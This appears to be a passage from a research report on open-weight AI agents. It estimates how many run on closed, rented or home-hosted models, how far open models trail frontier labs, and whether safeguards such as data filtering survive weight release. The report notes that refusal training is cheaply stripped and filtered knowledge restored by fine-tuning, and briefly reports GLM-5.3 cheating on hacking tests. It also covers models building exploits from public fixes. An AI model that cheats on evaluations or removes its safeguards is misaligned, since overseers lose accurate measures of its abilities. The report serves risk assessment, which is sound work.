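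Researchers at the security company Wiz then discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register accounts in a loop without hitting a limit, and Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script. The average may well combine a few owners who registered huge numbers of accounts with many who registered one or two.

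Platformer reported about 124,000 posts, so even if each came from a different account, more than nine in ten accounts had never posted. Some of those may have commented or voted.

The 17,000 owners are a much better measure than the 1.5 million accounts, but they aren't a count of OpenClaw users. Many OpenClaw users had no reason to join Moltbook, and people could join without OpenClaw. The database shows only that thousands of people connected an agent, or something presented as one, to a public experiment within days.

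### What internet scans find

Scans detect running software, so they are firmer evidence. An owner manages OpenClaw through a control page in a web browser. By default, only the machine that runs OpenClaw can open the page, but some owners make it reachable from the internet, where security companies can find it.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a search for this page's title. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how the security company Bitsight scans OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel) daily. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* covers a third company's scan. The most recent dated count is in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which used Censys' data.

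| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed installations | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two older names in the title |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | More than 30,000 | All distinct installations seen over the period |
| February | SecurityScorecard | More than 40,000 | The first 24 hours of scanning |
| February | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts | 135,000 | The peak |
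| March 31 | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Installations that responded around that day |

All these scans miss owners who kept the control page private, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends. An agent on a home laptop would not normally appear, nor would one behind a tunnel, a service that gives the owner remote access without exposing the page. Censys notes that many owners reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnels, but that nobody has published a reliable count. Censys also searched only for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, although the first installations under the name OpenClaw had appeared the day before. Cruz would have missed anyone who changed the default port.

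The scans can also count the same owner more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address. A total collected over two weeks may include both an installation that someone deleted after a day and its replacement. Researchers also set up decoys to attract attackers, and a scan may mistake these for real agents.

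CyberDesserts attributes the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 partly to owners who had read the security warnings. The two totals come from different companies, so differences in method may explain some of the fall. An agent also drops out of the count if its owner closes the port, even if it keeps running. The scans therefore can't show whether use was rising or falling that spring, but they do show that tens of thousands of installations were running on reachable machines, so the total was at least that high.

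### Adoption in China

Scans suggest that China has at least as many exposed OpenClaw installations as the United States, and perhaps far more. Bitsight's researchers found that a supposed map of users that circulated in OpenClaw's first days instead showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

On January 31, Censys still found more installations in the United States than in any other country, with China second. By March 31, about half of the installations in CyberDesserts' count were on servers of three Chinese cloud companies: about 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* exists in two undated versions. One puts 38% of installations in China and 23% in the United States, and the other puts 30% in China and 29% in the United States. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* lists 605,904 installations, 57%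 of them in China, the highest share of these counts. Its figures deserve less weight because its total is more than six times any of Bitsight's and the site promotes a product for securing agents.

These shares describe where servers are, and people can rent a server in another country. Owners who use cloud servers are also easier to find than those who use a computer at home. If Chinese owners rely more on the cloud, the scans overstate China's share. But Steinberger's impression supports a large share. He said in an April talk that the Chinese user base is larger than that of any other continent, according to notes published as *OpenClaw Foundation*.

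Chinese officials both encouraged and tried to contain this growth. In March, according to CyberDesserts, people gathered outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for mass installation events, and the cities of Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidized companies that built on OpenClaw. On March 11 the authorities restricted OpenClaw on office devices at government agencies and state-run enterprises. Bank employees had to declare any copies they had already installed. The restrictions didn't cover private developers and startups, who probably account for most of the exposed installations on Chinese clouds.

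China's share matters for lab-centered plans because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China. Some people there get around this, but a typical Chinese owner will find it easier to rent a model from a Chinese company. Most of the leading Chinese developers also publish their weights. American labs can do little about an agent that runs on a Chinese model, but the Chinese government can order the company hosting the model to stop the agent.

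### Which models the agents use

Scans detect the harness, which looks much the same whether it runs Claude or a downloaded Qwen. Early on, many agents probably used Claude, since *Agents Unleashed* lists Claude Opus as one of OpenClaw's two defaults, alongside Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The best public evidence for the period since then comes from OpenRouter, a routing service that publishes how many tokens each model handles.

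OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks models by how many tokens they processed for OpenClaw over the previous 30 days. In early December 2026, the total was 10.5 trillion tokens across 504 models.

| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share of OpenClaw's total |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia | 5.35 | 51% |
| Step 5 Preview, from StepFun | 3.03 | 29% |
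| GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI | 0.125 | 1% |
| The 494 models outside the top ten | about 2 | 19% |

The four developers in the first row usually publish their weights. If those eight models are open-weight and everything else is closed, open-weight models handled 51% of the traffic. If only GPT-6 Luna is closed, they handled 99%. OpenRouter's overall traffic also leans toward open-weight models, as its top ten for August showed. Mozilla also reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

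However, OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes models that run on the owner's hardware. Someone who wants Claude can also buy access directly from Anthropic, so Claude's absence from OpenClaw's top ten doesn't show that few agents use it. People who like to compare many cheap models have more reason to use OpenRouter. Tokens measure work rather than the number of agents, so one busy agent on a cheap model can use more tokens than a hundred agents that each handle a few emails on an expensive one.

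The traffic figures help estimate the total number of agents. OpenClaw's default half-hourly checklist means 48 prompts a day. If each prompt uses 10,000 tokens, an agent uses about half a million tokens a day before it does any other work. At that rate, OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter, about 350 billion tokens a day, would correspond to 700,000 agents, or to only 70,000 if the average agent is busier and uses five million tokens a day. Many other agents connect directly to a lab or host rather than through OpenRouter, so the number of active OpenClaw agents is probably between a hundred thousand and a few million.

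The same figures suggest that use on OpenRouter has fallen. In April, according to Claw Times, OpenClaw processed 822 billion tokens a day there, nearly three times as many as the next program. By December it had lost more than half of that traffic and ranked ninth, a decline that the star count did not show. Some owners may have moved to other services, and newer versions may use fewer tokens for the same task.

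Traffic at a single hosting company, Fireworks, shows how large the rental market has become. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. It puts this at twice the end-of-March volume of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The article appeared in August, and OpenAI's volume may have grown a great deal since March. The comparison also leaves out ChatGPT.

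Individuals' agents probably account for only a small part of Fireworks' traffic. All of OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter is less than 1% of what Fireworks handles, and many businesses build products on rented models. But these businesses make it worthwhile for companies like Fireworks to keep strong open-weight models running, so an individual can rent one within minutes.

Surveys avoid OpenRouter's bias. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found in 2026 that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones. Half use both, 29% use only open models and 21% use only closed ones. Open models were more popular in every region except South America and Western Europe. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to put open models into finished products than closed ones, so some developers may only be experimenting with open models.

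The survey is also limited as evidence about agents. It covered about 1,400 developers, who know more about models than the average person who installs OpenClaw, and its questions covered models used for any purpose, not just agents. Its headline figures don't separate renting an open model from running one on one's own hardware.

There is the least evidence about that last group. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac Minis sold out when OpenClaw became popular. But buyers wanted a separate machine for the harness and could still connect it to Claude. Cruz mentions servers that cost $5 a month, which can run OpenClaw but not a strong model. Since March, Nvidia has offered NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw and an open model with a single command. That makes local models easier to set up, but owners still need the hardware. In Mozilla's survey, the most common difficulty with open models was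 the cost of infrastructure and computing, named by 27%.

### An estimate of the split

The split among the three ways of running an agent depends on what share of agents use a closed model and what share of the rest run on their owners' hardware.

If agent owners choose models as the developers in Mozilla's survey do, roughly 21% to 71% of them run their agent on a closed model. The low figure counts only those who use closed models exclusively, and the high figure adds everyone who uses both open and closed models. The midpoint is 46%, but OpenRouter's traffic and the many installations in China both point to a lower number, so 40% is a reasonable best guess.

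No survey measures the second share, the proportion of agents on open-weight models that run on the owner's hardware. Most people lack a powerful graphics card, and renting is cheap, but OpenClaw appeals to hobbyists who want to own their AI. Suppose the share is between 10% and 40%, with 20% as the best guess. The best guess for the share of all agents is then 12% (20% of 60%), with a range from about 3% (10% of 29%) to about 32% (40% of 79%).

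| Way of running the agent | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a lab's closed model | 21% | 40% | 71% |
| On a rented open-weight model | 17% | 48% | 71% |
| On an open-weight model on the owner's hardware | 3% | 12% | 32% |

The ranges for closed and rented models overlap so much that either could be more common. Agents on the owner's hardware are a minority under all these assumptions, though not necessarily a small number. If a million agents are active, the best guess is that 120,000 of them run where no outside company can read what the model writes, with a range of about 30,000 to 320,000. The estimate counts all agents equally, so it doesn't measure how many could do serious damage.

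It also describes what agents use on an ordinary day. This may overstate how many agents the labs could stop for good, because half of the developers in Mozilla's survey already use both kinds of model and could easily switch.

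## How far open-weight models trail the labs

Agents on open-weight models may already outnumber those on closed ones, but they run on weaker models. Open-weight models reach a given level of capability later than closed models do. Most recent estimates put this lag at two to seven months, and four is typical. The lag is longer for agents on home computers.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model's size largely determines who can run it. Each of its parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, normally takes up two bytes. People who run models often compress each parameter to half a byte, which loses some quality but means a billion parameters need only about half a gigabyte. For seven releases, the table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the compressed weights. In practice a model needs somewhat more memory, because the chips must also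 store the text they are processing.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Compressed size | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (largest version) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 33 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
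| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |

Meta intended LLaMA for selected researchers, but after it leaked, anyone could get it. The smallest version had 7 billion parameters and took up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed, so it could run on an ordinary laptop. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and Cloutier and colleagues call its largest version the first open model to approach the frontier.

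A year later, Llama 3.1 405B came closer to the best closed models, but it was far too big for a home computer. It mainly helped hosting companies, universities and businesses, which could now run a model of that class themselves.

DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model whose license let anyone use, change and sell it. DeepSeek also published much smaller models, distilled from R1, for people with modest hardware. R1 attracted a lot of attention, though Cloutier and colleagues say that no one used it for economically valuable work. OpenAI then released gpt-oss, a reasoning model that could run on a single H100, with a smaller version for ordinary graphics cards.

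Kimi K3 made a strong agent available to anyone who could rent one. Cloutier and colleagues consider K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But K3 has 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size, and *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) describes running it on one consumer machine as nearly impossible. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all 2.8 trillion must still be in memory.

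### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. By his count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

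The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3 the lag was 93 days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced paid access to the model in late October, nearly two weeks before the weights came out.

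Epoch AI allows for this growth by calculating the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaging the results. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score and recalculates that score many times on random resamples of the data. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably a little worse can still count as equal. Under this rule, the average lag is four months. If the open-weight model needed the higher score, the average would be six months.

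Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail the labs by 4.4 months, based on data on the length of tasks that models can finish. The remaining estimates are for particular models, and most of these estimates cover cyberattack skills.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but an agent's work is closer to the long attack than to the short tasks.

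| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General score on the day of release, five models | 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General score, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general score | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
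| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cyberattack skills than in general ability, while CAISI finds the opposite. They tested different versions of GLM on different benchmarks, so their results give little basis for saying which kind of ability spreads faster.

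It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the models of early and mid-2025, so by its measurements the gap on cyberattacks has narrowed. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Around June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line from an Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on about December 3, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

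Cloutier and colleagues argue that such failures occur because the gap moves in cycles. In their account, a frontier lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By their measurements, each round of catching up has taken half as long as the one before. A straight line fitted to the gap while the others are catching up will always point to zero, because it leaves out the next jump.

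The lag also depends on the developer's country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Among open-weight models, however, the best Chinese one is now about three months ahead of the best American one. A company that had to switch from the Chinese K3.1 Pro to the American Ergo would therefore be about six months behind the labs instead of three.

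### A steady lag and a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the closed models are. That also depends on how fast they improve.

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the closed frontier and an open-weight model is

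ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

Mozilla estimated that the task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). The best closed model in Mozilla's comparison could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model would manage about 7 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). With the same lag, the ratio would be about 2.3 (2^(4.4 ÷ 3.6)).

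| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (K3.1 Pro at release) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6.5 months (cyberattack skills, by Barry's estimate) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 10 |

So the gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same. To keep the ratio at 1.74 after the speedup, developers of open-weight models would have had to cut their lag from 4.4 months to 2.9. The gap in hours grows even without a speedup. At the slower rate, the length of task that the labs' models can handle would rise from 12 hours to 48 in 11 months, and the length for open-weight models would rise from 7 hours to 28, so the difference would grow from 5 hours to 20.

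Mozilla estimated that open-weight models doubled their task length every 3.9 months, faster than its estimate for frontier models. If both trends had continued, open-weight models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the frontier's doubling time is slightly shorter than 3.9 months, so open-weight models would no longer catch up unless they have sped up too.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the ratio between 2.2 and 2.6.

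Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed, and the observed length had also grown more slowly. If useful ability doubles more slowly than benchmark ability, a 4.4-month lag amounts to less than a 2.3-fold gap in practice.

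*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports other evidence for the speedup. METR examined Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, four months bring as much progress as eight did before, though Kokotajlo's argument assumes a far greater speedup.

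### Why the real gap may differ

Developers can choose which benchmarks to publish and can train for the well-known ones. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But 问舟 reported that K3.1 Pro came only thirteenth on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions. Agent Arena infers an agent's performance from signs such as users' complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro was still first among open-weight models in that ranking.

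Epoch AI likewise says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. For instance, *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, and few developers train for furniture assembly. A model can also raise its score by cheating. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some correct answers in tests of its hacking skills (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

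Averages also hide large differences between skills. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building web pages but was clearly behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Finding facts in long texts matters more than web design for an agent that has to keep track of weeks of email.

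The labs' lead is longer than public scores suggest because they have unreleased models. Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it. K3.1 Pro would then have been about four months behind at its own release, instead of two. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before publishing it, so the gap between the two companies' private models would be shorter. But the gap between a lab's private model and a published open-weight one matters more to the public, because it is the longest warning a lab could give before a comparable open-weight model is published.

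Even in cyberattack skills, where Anthropic had jumped ahead, its lead was short. When it announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April, Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in those skills. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, released in August, is also strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, and Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further back.

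We also can't tell from the estimates how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Withholding a model should slow distillation. Z.ai is very unlikely to have distilled Mythos Preview, since only vetted partners could use it. It could have learned from other strong models that were commercially available, such as GPT-5.5, or made the advance itself.

Weights can also gain abilities after their release, as Llama 3's did. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which teaches an already trained model particular skills. Moonshot also changed part of the design so the model could process long texts with less computation. K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when it came out. About three months later, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, even though the frontier had advanced. Moonshot did this work, but any group with K3's weights and enough chips could have tried something similar. A lag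 measured on the day of release therefore understates what people will eventually do with the weights.

AISI notes that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One attempt at AISI's long attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, but the extra attempts would help only on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

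### From the data center to a home computer

The lag of about four months applies to people who rent a model or own a lot of hardware. Renting the 18 H100s needed to run K3.1 Pro would cost $54 an hour at $3 per chip, so most owners of an OpenClaw agent would rent access by the token instead.

The next step down is a single server, often with eight chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed Ergo but not for K3.1 Pro. According to Mozilla, the best model that fit on one server in September scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fit on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. For comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by nine points on a slightly earlier version of the index.

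Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, an ability that appears in a closed model in January would reach hosting companies around May and home computers by the following January. Someone who runs an agent at home would therefore wait up to eight months longer than someone who rents access to a hosted model.

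At METR's latest doubling time, a 12-month lag means a tenfold difference in the length of tasks a model can handle. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model a year behind would handle tasks of about 2.7 hours. It might answer email reliably and still fail at a long break-in. But if a model could do harm with a single dangerous answer, the lag would only delay that harm by a year.

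### What four months allow

Governments can test a model in that time. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyberattack skills on September 17, the month after the model's release. If it tested a closed model as quickly, officials would have about three months to act on the results before an open-weight model caught up. That is enough time to warn hospitals and utilities, send specialists to the most exposed ones, or issue an emergency order like the one against Fable 5. It is rarely enough to pass a law.

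Project Glasswing tested what defenders of software can do with such a lead, which lasted about four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws, but the backlog of repairs limited what they gained.

Open-weight models also make it cheap to exploit a flaw by studying its fix. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox repair before it ships the update to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published code. The model identified the flaw and built an exploit for about $1,000 of computing per attack, and it succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. Once a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. An attacker can use a weaker model than the one that found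 the flaw, so the defenders' lead in finding flaws protects users less unless the update reaches them almost as soon as the code is public.

By October, a wave of newly disclosed flaws was straining the people who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet. But a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week the way ransomware gangs can.

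Four months would be enough for only the quickest preparations against a biological attack, such as buying masks. If a lab told officials about a dangerous model two months before releasing it, they would have six months to prepare instead of four.

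## Whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights

An ability that reaches open-weight models four months late is less dangerous if some protection comes with the weights. Filters, monitoring and bans don't come with them, because they depend on whoever runs the model. The only protection that comes with the weights is what the developer trained into the model or kept out of it.

### Refusing to use knowledge and never having it

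A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of tokens of text. The developer later trains it to act as an assistant and refuse dangerous requests, which mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. If so, a model trained to refuse could still reveal dangerous knowledge, unless it never learned that knowledge in the first place.

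Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. To make protection last, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a method called data filtering, or to train models in ways that make later changes difficult.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to test whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would tend to know. They didn't test whether the models could help make a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They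 also made a harder version that never shows the model the choices side by side.

The filter used a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in. An optional second check used a small model, trained on examples labeled by experts, to judge the rest. The strictest filter skipped this check and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used the second check in the final phase and removed 4.96% there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

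On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of general ability on questions from 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. They warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss, because the filter also caught many harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

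The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. After 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the models still contained much less knowledge of those subjects than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated text, as a company might do innocently. The same training restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

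Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when they could read the summary before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

This weakness matters for agents because a harness can give the model a browser. An OpenClaw agent running on a filtered model could look up a paper and work from it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. But experts search better than beginners, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain worse at the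 task than an unfiltered one, even with a browser. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the fake documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

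Casper and colleagues cite another study, which found that filtering the training data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They can't say why the results differ, since developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement on a few hundred, but it is still not much training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of that length costs about $50 in rented computing, and conclude that someone with suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

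Suitable text may be much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP documents and tests, which cover harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a model dangerous biology would need comparable material on subjects that have few experts, who are careful about what they publish. The researchers don't know how good the material would have to be.

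Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the missing data were easy to get. They removed viral proteins from a large database of protein sequences, then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the remaining sequences instead of on ordinary text. Filtering hurt the larger models more. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Training the filtered models on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability.

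For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing. A model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation as one a twentieth of its size, so restoring a missing subject to a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro could cost far more, though probably still much less than training it did. Even so, the protein experiment suggests that filtering gives little lasting protection when anyone can download the missing data.

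### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot applied filtering to a model near the frontier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The company removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

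Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the flawed program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports four models' scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
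| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The difference would matter little to an attacker who can try a break-in many times.

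One explanation is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program goes wrong. A developer can remove documents about exploits from the training data, but a model that reads code well and can carry out long tasks may still work out much of what they contained. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from other knowledge, because a model can be very good at programming or history without knowing anything about viruses.

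Moonshot also filtered later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the start of pretraining. It built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The comparison can't separate the effect of late filtering from that of the overlap. Training a model from scratch without security material might lower the score further, but it could also make the model worse at writing secure code and helping defenders find flaws.

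Other developers' open models also limit what Moonshot's filtering can achieve. By Moonshot's own measurements, DeepSeek's open model is better at hacking, so an attacker could download that one instead. Small groups can also add hacking skills to open models themselves. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven improved the hacking abilities of existing open-weight models through further training.

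Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a narrower aim than making its models harmless. The company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets no fixed limit, because whenever a lab sells access to a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a better one too. It does give defenders some time with the stronger closed models, as Toner's adaptation buffer requires. Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

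The developer of another model, Beam, also excluded exploit collections, malware code and descriptions of attackers' methods from its training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's hacking as "competent but clearly bounded", based on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. Moonshot's result is more informative because it compares the same model with and without the removal, whereas a low score alone could mean that a model is weak.

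### What researchers still don't know how to do

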